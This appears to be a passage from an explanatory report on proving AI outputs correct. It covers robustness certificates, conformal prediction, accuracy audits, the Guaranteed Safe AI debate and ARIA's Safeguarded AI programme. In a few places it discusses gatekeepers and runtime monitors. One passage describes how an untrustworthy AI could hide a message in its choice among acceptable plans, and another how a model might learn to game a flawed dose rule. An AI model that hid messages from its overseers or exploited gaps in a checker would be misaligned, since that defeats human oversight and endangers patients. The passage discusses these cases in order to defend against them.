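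*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal values for every 32 tokens. Someone who has the model can check the fingerprint faster than the model produced the text. In the paper's tests, the method caught every change of prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm, but it has no proved limit on its errors. Other approaches rely on trusting someone instead of on cryptography. A secure chip can attest to which program it ran, if the user trusts the manufacturer. If two servers run the same model and at least one is honest, a short procedure can settle any disagreement between them.

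Even if these checks worked perfectly, they would confirm only that the right model ran. An integrity proof can help prove correctness if F, the program it covers, is itself a sound checker. A hospital could then prove to an outsider, without revealing the patient's data, that the checker had accepted an output. For a scan, however, someone would first have to write a checker that can recognise a missed tumour.

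### Proof that small changes leave the label alone

A *robustness certificate* concerns images close to the scan. For a classifier f, a scan x and a radius r, it establishes that

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

Here ‖x′ − x‖ measures the distance between two images, for example as the largest change in any pixel. The images within distance r of the scan form a "ball" of radius r around it. Researchers developed such certificates after finding that changes too small for a person to notice could flip a classifier's label. If the certificate covers the label "no tumour", noise or tampering within the radius cannot have changed the label from "tumour".

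One way to obtain a certificate is *bound propagation*, which computes a range for every number in the network. Take a toy network with two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2. It computes

h = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and score = 2h − 0.3,

and returns "no tumour" if the score is positive. For this scan, the score is 0.5. Now let each pixel change by up to 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.3, h lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and the score lies between 0.1 and 0.9. It stays positive, so the label has a certificate with radius 0.1. With a radius of 0.15, the range would be −0.1 to 1.1 and the method would give no certificate.

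In a deep network, the computed ranges are usually wider than the true ones because the simplest form of the method does not account for many neurons depending on the same pixels. The method may therefore fail to certify a stable label, but it will not certify an unstable one, except through rounding errors.

*Randomized smoothing* works with networks that are too large for useful bounds. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave the standard analysis in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the original classifier on many noisy copies and returns the most common label. If this label has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, it stays the most common label for every image closer than

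r = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The result holds because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of its noisy copies only slightly. The old and new distributions overlap so much that the probability of any label can change only by a limited amount.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 0.58 for pixel values between 0 and 1. For a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, that allows a uniform change of 0.0026 per pixel, which is less than one step on the usual 256-level grey scale. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because the method estimates p from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of error.

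A stable label can still be wrong. A program that labels every scan "no tumour" has a certificate of unlimited radius for every patient, since no change to the image alters the label. If 1% of patients have tumours, the program is also 99% accurate. Stability even forces an error if the certified ball contains one image with a tumour and one without, because both get the same label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this problem with images of digits. After small changes to the images, people saw a different digit, but certified models kept the old label.

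To infer correctness from stability, a hospital would need to know the true diagnosis for some image inside the ball and that the true diagnosis is the same throughout the ball. Researchers often report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a model labels correctly and with a certificate of a given radius. This measure uses the true labels, but it is an average over test images whose labels the researchers already knew.

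### Sets that contain the truth at a stated rate

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Set aside n scans with confirmed diagnoses that the model did not see in training.
2. Give each of them a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the truth surprised the model.
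3. Choose an error rate α and put the scores in increasing order. Take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new scan, score each possible label in the same way and return every label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

Suppose α is 0.1 and the nine reserved scans have scores of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35 and 0.60. Since 10 × 0.9 = 9, the threshold is the ninth score, 0.60. For a new scan, the model gives "no tumour" a probability of 0.93 and "tumour" 0.07. Their scores are 0.07 and 0.93, so only "no tumour" falls below the threshold and enters the set. For a less certain scan with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, both scores are below the threshold and the set contains both labels.

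The resulting coverage guarantee is

Pr[Y ∈ C(X)] ≥ 1 − α,

where X is the new scan, Y its true diagnosis and C(X) the returned set. The proof is short. The set leaves out the true diagnosis only if its score is higher than all nine reserved scores. If the ten scans are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, then each is equally likely to have the highest score, and the new scan has it at most one time in ten. The argument needs no assumption about the model, which may be badly wrong. It fails if the new scan comes from a different kind of patient or machine.

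The 90% probability is over both the reserved scans and the new one. It does not mean that a patient whose set is {no tumour} has a 90% chance of being healthy. If 1% of scans show a tumour, a procedure that always returned {no tumour} would have 99% coverage but miss every tumour.

A hospital can fix this problem by calibrating separately on scans with confirmed tumours. Then, on average, at least 90% of patients with tumours will get a set that includes "tumour". But each group needs at least nine reserved cases for 90% coverage, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. Coverage may still be much lower for patients with a rare type of tumour.

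### Why coverage cannot hold for every input

The obvious improvement would be to demand 90% coverage for each individual scan:

Pr[Y ∈ C(X) | X = x] ≥ 1 − α for almost every x.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman (2014), in *Distribution-free prediction bands for non-parametric regression*, proved that if exact inputs never recur, no useful method can guarantee a chosen probability of covering the true answer at each particular input for every possible distribution of data. For a numerical prediction, such as the diameter of a tumour, the intervals would have to be infinitely long on average at almost every input.

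The same reasoning applies to labels. Suppose a hospital receives a scan that clearly shows healthy lungs. It has never seen exactly this image before, so its data cannot rule out a world in which the few almost identical images all show tumours. The method must reach 90% coverage in that world too, and since it sees practically the same data in both worlds, it must include "tumour" about 90% of the time. It must also include "no tumour" about 90% of the time, because that is the correct label for healthy lungs. Most of its sets therefore contain both labels and give the doctor almost no information.

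In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2021), Foygel Barber, Candès and colleagues examined a compromise that requires coverage of 1 − α within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for an overall error rate of αδ. For 90% coverage in every group of at least 1%, the overall coverage must then be 99.9%. Errors affect at most 0.1% of all patients, which is no more than a tenth of any such group. They proved that no method can do much better if the guarantee must cover every possible group of at least that size. Better results are possible for a limited list of groups chosen in advance, or with assumptions about how diagnoses vary between similar scans, in which case the guarantee depends on those assumptions.

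Even coverage for each exact scan would be a probability, not a proof that the label is right. It would still help a lot in deciding which scans a radiologist should read, and ordinary conformal sets already help with that.

### Proof that a model is accurate on average

A vendor may also want to prove the accuracy figure. To check it, an auditor normally has to collect a large sample of scans and establish the true diagnosis for each. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how to shift most of this work to the vendor without requiring the auditor to trust the vendor.

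In the simplest protocol, the auditor collects scans after the vendor has finished training the model. The vendor reports whether the model was right on each scan, and the auditor checks that the average matches the claimed accuracy. The auditor then establishes the true diagnosis for a random sample of the scans. Suppose there are 10,000 scans and the vendor overstates the accuracy on them by one percentage point. At least 100 of its reports must be false, so each random check has at least a 1% chance of finding one. If the auditor confirms 300 diagnoses instead of all 10,000, the chance of missing every false report is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

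To detect a discrepancy of g, the auditor needs a number of scans proportional to 1/g² but has to evaluate only a number proportional to 1/g. Couteau and colleagues prove that interaction cannot reduce the number of scans needed unless the accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. The auditor can use fewer scans if both sides share a program that generates artificial ones, but the proof then concerns the model's accuracy on artificial scans.

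Disagreement between experts weakens the method. If the auditor's and the vendor's radiologists disagree on a share κ of the scans, the usable gap shrinks from g to g − 2κ. For a gap of one percentage point, disagreement on 0.5% of scans removes the guarantee.

A model that is accurate at the auditor's hospital may not be accurate at another. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, design certificates that a developer publishes once and each user checks against a modest sample of their own data. If the check succeeds, the learned model is, with high probability, a valid result of the training method for that user's population, even if the developer's data came from elsewhere. Checking takes far less data than training. For a training method that asks k questions about the data, each depending on earlier answers, the sample needed for checking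 grows with the logarithm of k, while the sample needed for training grows with roughly the square root of k. But the user's computer must still retrace the training calculation, which limits the method for large models.

A vendor could combine these proofs with an integrity proof. The hospital would then know that this "no tumour" label came from a model that is 99.9% accurate on the kind of patients the hospital treats. That is much more than most hospitals know today, but this patient could still be among the 0.1% that the model gets wrong.

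### The guarantees side by side

| Guarantee | What it establishes | What it is about | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity proof | The committed model returns "no tumour" for this scan | One run of the model | The cryptography is secure, and the constraints describe the intended model |
| Sampling-based check of a run | The server probably did not use a very different model | One run, with better detection over many | Models that behave differently also differ internally, as in the experiments |
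| Robustness certificate | Every image within distance r gets the same label | A ball of images around this scan | The bounds are right, or the small sampling error did not occur |
| Coverage guarantee | Sets contain the true diagnosis at a rate of at least 1 − α | A procedure over many patients | New and reserved scans are exchangeable |
| Proof of average performance | The claimed accuracy is right to within a stated gap | A model over a population | The auditor's sample is representative, experts largely agree, and the model has not changed |
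| Per-instance proof of correctness | The label meets the specification, up to the soundness error | This output for this scan | The specification, input data, checker and hardware are right |

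## What counts as a correct output

A checker can establish only that an output meets a specification. Everybody accepts the specification for a greatest common divisor, but many outputs in medicine, finance and infrastructure have no agreed specification. Before asking for a proof, a hospital or a bank has to work out how much of what makes an output correct can be written down, and whether a checker would have the data to test it.

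### Complete, partial and missing specifications

A *complete specification* accepts every correct output and no others. For example, a specification for power-grid dispatch can require the cheapest way to divide demand among power stations within stated limits. Suppose customers need 100 megawatt-hours, station A can supply up to 60 at £40 each, and station B can supply the rest at £70 each. Any schedule costs £7,000 minus £30 for each megawatt-hour from A, so the cheapest takes 60 from A and costs £5,200. A checker can confirm this with a few sums.

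A *partial specification* gives conditions that every correct output meets, but some incorrect outputs meet them too. For example, a hypothetical drug might have a maximum single dose of 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The limit for a 12-kilogram child is then 180 milligrams, so a checker can prove that a dose of 150 milligrams is within it. The checker would also accept a dose of 1 milligram, which would have no effect, or 150 milligrams for a child who doesn't need the drug. The proof is useful because it rules out an overdose, but it doesn't establish that the prescription is correct.

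Other outputs, such as a judgement that a shadow on a scan is a tumour or a prediction that a borrower will repay, have no specification that a checker could apply. The label "tumour" is right if the patient has a tumour, but the checker has only the scan. Suppose two patients have identical scans, but one has a tumour and the other has a harmless scar. If the checker can ever accept "tumour" for that scan, it can accept a wrong label for the patient with the scar, and if it never does, the other patient's correct label has no proof. A certificate cannot separate the two cases, because soundness has to hold against every prover, and a dishonest prover could send the same certificate for both patients.

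A biopsy would distinguish them by adding to the input, but the proof would then depend on the pathologist's report. With loans, the missing fact does not yet exist. Two applicants can submit identical forms, and one may lose a job next year. The lender can find out who repays only after making the loan.

Parts of these outputs may still have a specification. A program can check that the reported width of a shadow matches the outline drawn on the scan, or that a lender applied its own published rules. Even with such a proof, the diagnosis or forecast is still a prediction.

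### Correctness and truth

Even a complete specification covers only the data the checker receives, which may not match the world. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) distinguishes *semantic verification*, which would establish that a diagnosis is correct, from *computational verification*, which establishes that an output meets a stated specification given its inputs. Koomullil attempts only the second, because the first would require a formal description of the world.

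One of the paper's examples is a clinical tool that reports 95% support for a recommendation. The recommendation includes a claim that the patient's kidney function, 22 millilitres per minute, is within the drug's permitted range, but the drug label the tool retrieved contradicts this. A program can compare 22 with the range on the label, but it cannot check whether the patient's kidneys really clear 22 millilitres per minute. Koomullil considers this dependence on inputs unavoidable and wants every certificate to list its assumptions, so that a user can reject one whose assumptions look doubtful.

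For the dose limit, the list would include at least four things.

| What the proof takes as given | In the dose example | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | The weight shown on the scale | The scale needs recalibrating |
| Records | The weight in the child's file | Someone mistyped it or opened another child's file |
| A physical model | The risk depends on milligrams per kilogram | This child's kidneys clear the drug unusually slowly |
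| The choice of limits | 15 milligrams per kilogram | The committee that chose the limit set it too high |

Suppose a nurse types 21 kilograms instead of 12. The model proposes 300 milligrams, and the checker multiplies 15 milligrams per kilogram by 21, gets a limit of 315 and accepts. The proof is valid, but the child's real limit is 180 milligrams, and the accepted dose exceeds it by two-thirds. A better prover or a smaller soundness error would not prevent this, but a check on the input might, such as a rule that the recorded weight must be plausible for the child's age or that two people must weigh the child separately.

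The specification can also allow for a known measurement error. If the scale is accurate to within one kilogram, the checker can require a dose that is safe for every weight from 11 to 13 kilograms, which lowers the limit to 165 milligrams. This margin covers the scale's error but not the typing error of nine kilograms.

In a second thought experiment, all the data are right and the theorem is wrong. Suppose doctors also limit the drug to 60 milligrams per kilogram in any 24 hours, or 720 milligrams for this child, but a programmer writes the rule as a limit for each calendar day. The model then proposes 180 milligrams every three hours from 2 p.m. on Monday until 11 a.m. on Tuesday. Each dose is within its limit and each day's total is 720 milligrams, so the checker accepts the schedule. The child receives 1,440 milligrams in 21 hours, twice what the doctors meant to allow.

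That proof is valid, and the statement it proves about calendar days is true. The mistake is harder to contain than a typing error because it applies to every patient whose doses the checker approves. A model trained to get its outputs accepted might learn to produce such schedules.

Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that specifying correct behaviour faces fundamental limits as well as practical ones. Young shows that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so no fast general method for solving them is known. This matters less for per-instance proofs than it may appear to, because when the answer to an NP-complete problem is yes, there is always a certificate that a checker can test quickly. The hard work falls on the prover. But someone still has to write the specification, and no certificate can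 show that it is the right one.

### The argument for guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose to extend proofs from calculations to their effects on the world. Their starting point is that tests cannot put a rigorous bound on the harm a system may do. Nora Ammann, a co-author, sets out the alternative in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A powerful AI system would not act on the world directly. Its outputs would first pass through an arrangement with three components:

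- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how an output affects the system's surroundings.
- The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can audit. It therefore covers the work of both a prover and a checker.

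The argument is easier to examine in symbols. Let x be the present situation and y the system's output, and let M(x, y) be the set of all futures that the world model allows after y. The reasoning then has three premises:

1. What really happens after y is one of the futures in M(x, y).
2. Every future that the specification accepts is acceptable to the people it affects.
3. Every future in M(x, y) meets the specification.

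It follows that what really happens is acceptable. The verifier proves only the statement about M(x, y) and the specification. The conclusion also depends on a scientific claim, that the model includes the real future, and a judgement, that the specification captures what people care about. The mistyped weight makes the scientific claim false, because the model contains only futures of a 21-kilogram child, and the calendar-day rule makes the judgement false.

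The guarantee can also be probabilistic. The verifier would then prove that the chance of harm stays below a stated limit under every set of probabilities the model allows.

### Objections to the world model

The main written critique is Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), which also criticizes an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that made stronger claims. Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and nobody has a complete symbolic description of the physical world.

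The essay's main example is the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to guarantee that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. The guarantee did not cover the landing, or even a defective transistor in the same computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk, according to one analysis Dickson cites. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

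Dickson makes two related objections to proofs about living things. The first is complexity, since proving that a new virus is harmless would, in Dickson's view, require simulating it in a complete human body over several years. In 2022, leading researchers simulated a single simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The second is the amount of starting data required. When scientists at Google mapped about one-millionth of a human brain, the map took up 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that proposed proofs about DNA would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

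Ammann replies that the model can be imprecise as long as it is true. A prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is true whether the real figure turns out to be 20 or 45. Engineers enlarge M(x, y) until it is sure to include the real future, and they call the result a *sound over-approximation*. The checker then doesn't need exact starting data, just as it doesn't need the child's exact weight when it uses the range from 11 to 13 kilograms. However, some harmless outputs will fail the check. A dose of 170 milligrams is safe for a 12-kilogram child, but a checker that uses the wider range would reject it.

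This answers the demand for complete precision well, but the bound still needs evidence. Ammann's example of a useful simplification is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its developers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But nobody has proved how far the simulated bat can differ from a real one, so the model is not known to be sound.

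A wider range also does not help if the modellers left out a cause. For viruses, Ammann suggests comparing every protein that a virus can make with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect a person. Ammann accepts that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies. However, Dickson's essay mentions that a DNA sequence could also do harm if someone inserted it directly into human cells with a gene-editing tool. A proof that the virus cannot enter cells by itself does not cover that case.

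Omohundro defended the proposals in a comment under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that physicists already have complete formal laws for everything in ordinary human experience and that engineers can design new systems so that proofs about them are possible. Another commenter replied that nobody has worked out from those laws alone how water freezes. Engineers use approximations that suit one task, base them on measurements, and build in large safety margins for whatever the approximations leave out. Omohundro is right that the design matters, since a proof about a simple pump is more realistic than one about a body. But the pump's model would still come from measurements, which would be part of the trusted base.

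Ammann's other defence is a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions while the system is running. If they differ, a simpler and more cautious backup takes over. One such design, the "black-box simplex" architecture, needs only a proof, renewed every step or two, that the backup could still bring the system back to safety. It does not need a proof that the advanced controller is always safe. This also addresses Dickson's complaint that guarantees would hold only for short periods, at least in some cases. A short guarantee is enough for a controller that adjusts a machine many times a minute, because it has time to switch to the backup, but not for an injected dose, which cannot be taken back.

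### Objections to the specification

Dickson doubts that anyone can define harm well enough for a proof, and gives the example of a chatbot guaranteed never to misinform. Misinformation has no agreed definition, and its effects depend on the minds of unknown readers. Even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context, and the developer cannot know whether an answer will end up in a private email or a political speech.

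A commenter on the essay shows that the same difficulty arises in software. A program can come with a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, because that rule concerns the program's own behaviour. It is much harder to prove that a program will never trigger an undiscovered bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet, because the specification would have to describe every way harmless-looking messages could damage other systems.

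Supporters of the approach mostly respond by proposing narrower specifications. A reader of Dickson's essay objected that one of its targets was narrower than Dickson made it sound. The proposal was for DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, not for a proof that an arbitrary sequence is harmless. This is a partial specification, like the dose limit. Ammann similarly suggests specifying which states a system must not enter in a particular setting, without trying to capture everything people value. Ammann agrees that chatbots are a poor fit, because natural language is too open, and excludes problems that depend on what particular individuals will do. Electrical grids and supply chains are better candidates, since people understand them well and small disturbances do not make them unpredictable.

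A partial specification can allow several acceptable outputs, and an untrustworthy AI system could misuse its freedom to choose among them. If 1,024 plans all pass the check, the system can hide a ten-bit message in its choice of plan. Ammann proposes requiring a second proof that no other output is correct. The system can then only give the correct output or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. Where several outputs are acceptable, the designers could instead limit how many the system may choose from.

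The concession about individual behaviour is large because Ammann wants the approach to cover AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. The reader also asked what share of economically valuable work would remain if such systems were instead restricted to tasks with formally verified answers. That second question also matters in medicine, where much of the valuable work is diagnosis.

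### Objections to the verifier

Some of the disagreement is about how strong a guarantee the verifier should provide. Dickson takes the proposal to promise a failure rate of zero for AI systems in the physical world, and would find it much more reasonable if it offered rough estimates. Ammann calls this a false choice. A proof can show that something never happens, or that its probability is at most a stated number, for example that part of a machine has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15 degrees. Some calculations would also reach a correct bound if they ran for long enough, but nobody can fully trust the figure they give before then. A proved bound is stronger than an estimate but, like any such proof, holds only if the model it relies on is correct.

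Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a physical machine matches the one described in a proof. The machine could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door, and inspecting it fully would mean taking it apart. A chatbot's user cannot inspect the machine at all. Ammann proposes using cryptographic authentication to tie a certificate to a system, but acknowledges that this works only if people can trust the hardware. The problem is smaller for a per-instance proof, because the user runs the checker and doesn't need to know what produced the output. It still arises when a machine has to act on the output, since proving that 150 milligrams is a permitted dose does not establish that the pump delivers that amount.

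Dickson's last objection is that AI will help find proofs but won't help soon enough with the harder part, building models and specifications. Ammann expected AI assistants to help experts write both, for instance by suggesting surprising cases that a draft specification allows. The people who ran the UK programme based on these ideas soon had to take a position on this.

### What became of the UK programme

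The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, backed a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million and appointed Dalrymple to direct it. The programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would use a world model and a safety specification to check what other AI systems proposed to do.

ARIA's call for application projects, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), shows where the organisers thought the argument would work. A suitable problem had to be "known in principle", meaning that its difficulty did not lie in unsolved science or unobtainable measurements, and "predictable in principle", meaning that small errors in the starting data did not overwhelm the forecast. Both criteria test whether a world model could include the real future. ARIA's examples included power dispatch, the control of medical devices and the design of clinical trials. It hoped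 that an operator in such a field would be using the technology in practice by 2028.

The call excluded verified software because ARIA thought people already accepted that proofs of software correctness were possible and valuable. ARIA still considered software highly suitable, because the world model is already implicit in the logic of the specification.

ARIA had planned to give a single organisation £18 million for machine-learning research, and issued a call with a deadline of 1 October (ARIA, 2025), but it stopped the selection. Dalrymple gave the reason in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November: every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, so general-purpose models would probably soon have many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop. ARIA later also moved the main focus of the application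 projects to cybersecurity.

| Part of the programme | Original plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research | £18 million for one organisation | ARIA cancelled it and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof |
| Applications, first phase | £5.4 million for about ten teams | ARIA let the projects run to completion and considered extending a few |
| Applications, second phase | A little over £8 million for two to four teams | ARIA did not go ahead with the call for physical systems |
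| Cybersecurity | Not part of the 2024 applications call | ARIA opened a £20 million call in May 2026 and has funded eight projects |

One of the early application teams studied drug supply chains by interviewing more than 80 people in the industry and building mathematical models of how the chains work. The cancelled second phase would have taken a few such projects through a proof of concept to a product that an operator could use.

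ARIA did not attribute the change to a failure of the proofs. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the application projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than open access through a chat interface. That plan assumed that developers might hold back high-risk models, an assumption ARIA now regards as false. Because ARIA cancelled the main test on physical systems before it took place, the programme's history is weak evidence for either side of the debate. The programme has, however, moved to software, the field where the world model is least in doubt. ARIA accepts further cybersecurity proposals on a rolling basis and reviews them every quarter, according to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page.

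In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann, who had by then succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives a second reason for the change. An international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices among the later goals. For scientific models of systems whose causes are uncertain, such as epidemics or the climate, Ammann suggests that proofs may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

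### Specifications that people must audit

In the thesis, Ammann partly concedes Dickson's last objection. AI has become good at finding proofs that a small checker can test. As this work grows, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must then understand and audit carefully. Dickson also expected the difficulty to lie there. They still disagree about how much AI can help people with the audit.

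The programme is funding tools meant to help experts turn informal intentions into formal rules and to show them hidden assumptions, edge cases and counterexamples. For the calendar-day rule, such a tool might search for a schedule that obeys the rule and delivers as much of the drug as possible within a few hours. A pharmacist who would not spot the error in a page of logic would probably see at once that eight doses between Monday afternoon and Tuesday morning are too many.

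ARIA's cybersecurity call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), warns that proofs remove bugs only relative to a specification, which may be incomplete, and that the list of expected attacks may omit real ones. So in addition to review, ARIA pairs the teams that write verified software with an independent team that tries to break it. In each eight-week cycle, the developers spend six weeks building and verifying a component, the attackers spend one week trying to break in, and everyone spends the last week going over what they learned. ARIA also wants operators of critical infrastructure to help with the specifications, because they know the conditions in which the software will run.

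Adversarial testing can show that a rule fails to do what its writers intended, but not whether they intended the right thing. A dose limit or a grid's safety margin reflects a decision about how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. Ammann's thesis treats setting such limits as an open problem for social scientists as well as engineers, and calls for ways to let the people affected deliberate over the limits before anyone proves that a system stays within them.

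## When a proof is worth its cost

Someone has to pay for writing the specification, running the checker and dealing with outputs that come without a proof. For many outputs, an ordinary accuracy test is enough. A proof is most likely to repay its cost when six conditions hold:

1. A single error does serious harm that nobody can undo.
2. Nobody would notice the error in time to prevent the harm.
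3. The specification covers the hazard.
4. Checking an output is much cheaper than solving the problem.
5. There is a safe fallback for outputs without a proof.
6. The people who rely on the output can trust its inputs.

### Why each condition matters

Some errors are common but do little harm. In *CASP*, Li and Hai (2026) trained a model to speed up packing problems, which ask for the most valuable load within a weight limit. The model discarded items it predicted were not in the best load. On problems like those in its training data, it discarded part of the best load 83% of the time, but the loss was less than 0.15% of the value. The task is fully specified and easy to check, but a firm that loads vans would gain almost nothing from a proof.

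People catch other errors before they do damage. Suppose a hospital uses a model to divide its order for an antidote among several suppliers. If the antidote ran out, a patient could die. But staff count the stock every evening and can get more the next morning, so they would notice a bad order weeks before the shelf was empty.

A proof can also cover the wrong hazard. When a model chooses the treatment for a seriously ill child, the main danger may be that it treats the wrong disease, and proving that the dose is within its limit does little to reduce that danger.

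Checking a proof sometimes takes longer than solving the problem. *MaxSAT* solvers look for yes-or-no choices that satisfy as many weighted requirements as possible. In tests reported in *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025), recording a proof typically added 19% to the solving time, but checking the proof took 43 times as long as solving. At that rate, a plan that takes one minute to compute would take 43 minutes to check, which is too slow for an operator who needs a new plan every five minutes.

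The form of a proof greatly affects how much storage and computation it needs. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) describes a mathematical problem that researchers split into 38 parts. The certificates took up 14 gigabytes, and checking them took 33 minutes of processor time. A certificate from an earlier, undivided run would have exceeded a terabyte, too large for the checker. Interactive proofs can shift computation to the prover. According to *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026), they need more computation in total but less from the trusted checker.

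A proof checker most clearly needs a fallback when doing nothing is dangerous. If it rejects an autopilot's command a few seconds before touchdown because the command has no valid proof, leaving the controls where they are could also crash the aircraft. The check helps only if a simpler controller is ready to take over.

Finally, an output with a valid proof can still be harmful if the inputs are wrong, as with the 12-kilogram child whose weight a nurse typed as 21. The risk grows when a model also prepares the inputs. *RPX* (2026) describes certificates for optimization problems that AI agents have rewritten. A certificate establishes how the new numerical problem relates to the old one, but it would not reveal whether an agent had misread the plain-language request behind the numbers.

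### A simple cost model

A short formula combines most of these conditions. It is only an illustration, and the amounts below are invented. Let

- p be the chance of an error,
- h the harm that an error does,
- d the share of that harm that the specification covers,
- c the cost of checking one output,
- r the share of outputs without an accepted proof, and
- f the cost of using the fallback once.

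Without proofs, the expected harm from each output is p·h. With proofs, the harm outside the specification remains, and the user also pays for the checks and the fallback, so the total is

(1 − d)·p·h + c + r·f.

The proof pays if this total is less than p·h, which simplifies to

p·d·h > c + r·f.

*DATUM* (2026) presents a system for checking language models' spatial reasoning and scores checking methods in a similar way. It adds the cost of running the check, the cost of human review for each rejected or undecided case, and a penalty for each error that gets through.

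Suppose a hospital's model makes one error per 1,000 outputs, and each error causes £100,000 of harm. Each check costs £1, 5% of outputs have no accepted proof, and a clinician charges £100 to redo each of those. Checking outputs and redoing the unproven ones then costs an average of £1 + 0.05 × £100 = £6 per output.

Breaking written limits might account for 90% of the possible harm when a doctor has already chosen the drug and the model only schedules the doses, but only 5% when the model also chooses the treatment.

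| | Scheduling doses (d = 0.9) | Choosing the treatment (d = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided per output | £90 | £5 |
| Cost of checks and fallback | £6 | £6 |
| Net result | £84 gain | £1 loss |

The result also depends on how good the model is. If the error rate fell below one in 15,000 and the costs stayed the same, proofs would no longer be worth their cost even for dose schedules. But a better model might also prove more of its outputs, which would reduce the cost of the fallback.

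The formula assumes that nobody would otherwise catch the errors, that the inputs are right, that the checker never accepts an output that breaks the specification, and that the fallback does no harm. It puts a price on injury, and many people would refuse to put one on death. It also leaves out the cost of writing the specification and the checker. If that came to £500,000, the hospital would need about 6,000 dose schedules, at £84 each, to recover it.

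### What refusals cost

Li and Hai's experiments show how much a sound checker's refusal rate can vary from one kind of problem to another.

Their checker lets the model discard an item only if it can prove that the best load doesn't contain it. Suppose the weight limit is 10 kilograms, item A is worth £60 and weighs 5 kilograms, B is worth £50 and weighs 5, and C is worth £20 and weighs 4. A and B together are worth £110. A load that includes C has 6 kilograms left, enough for A and, if the firm could cut items up, a fifth of B. That load would be worth £20 + £60 + £10 = £90, and no real load with C can be worth more. Since £90 is less than £110, the checker lets the model discard C.

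Li and Hai used the same trained predictions in two ways, discarding either everything the model suggested removing or only the parts that passed the check. They tested both methods on kinds of problems the model had not trained on. Besides packing, they used *set cover*, which is like choosing the cheapest group of ambulance stations that can reach every district.

| Unfamiliar problems | Without the check | With the check | Effect of the check on pruning |
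|---|---|---|---|
| Set cover | No valid solution in up to 10 of 30 problems | Always a valid solution, at most 0.071% worse than the best | Almost none: 93.1% of options discarded instead of 93.2% |
| Packing | Best load lost in 97.9% of problems, with up to 26.2% of its value | Best load kept in all 48 problems | Checker accepted 3.8% of predictions on one hard type and none on the other |

Set-cover failures fell as the model had to be more confident before discarding an option, from 10 at the lowest of three confidence thresholds to 5 at the middle one and none at the highest. Even at the highest threshold, 17% of the solutions were worse than the best.

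The packing results show a drawback of requiring soundness. When items have nearly the same value per kilogram, loads with and without a given item have almost the same upper limit, so the test cannot rule anything out. The acceptance rate is measured over individual predictions, so it is not quite the same as 1 − r. But if the checker accepts none of them, the user has to solve the original problem in full after computing the predictions and running the checks.

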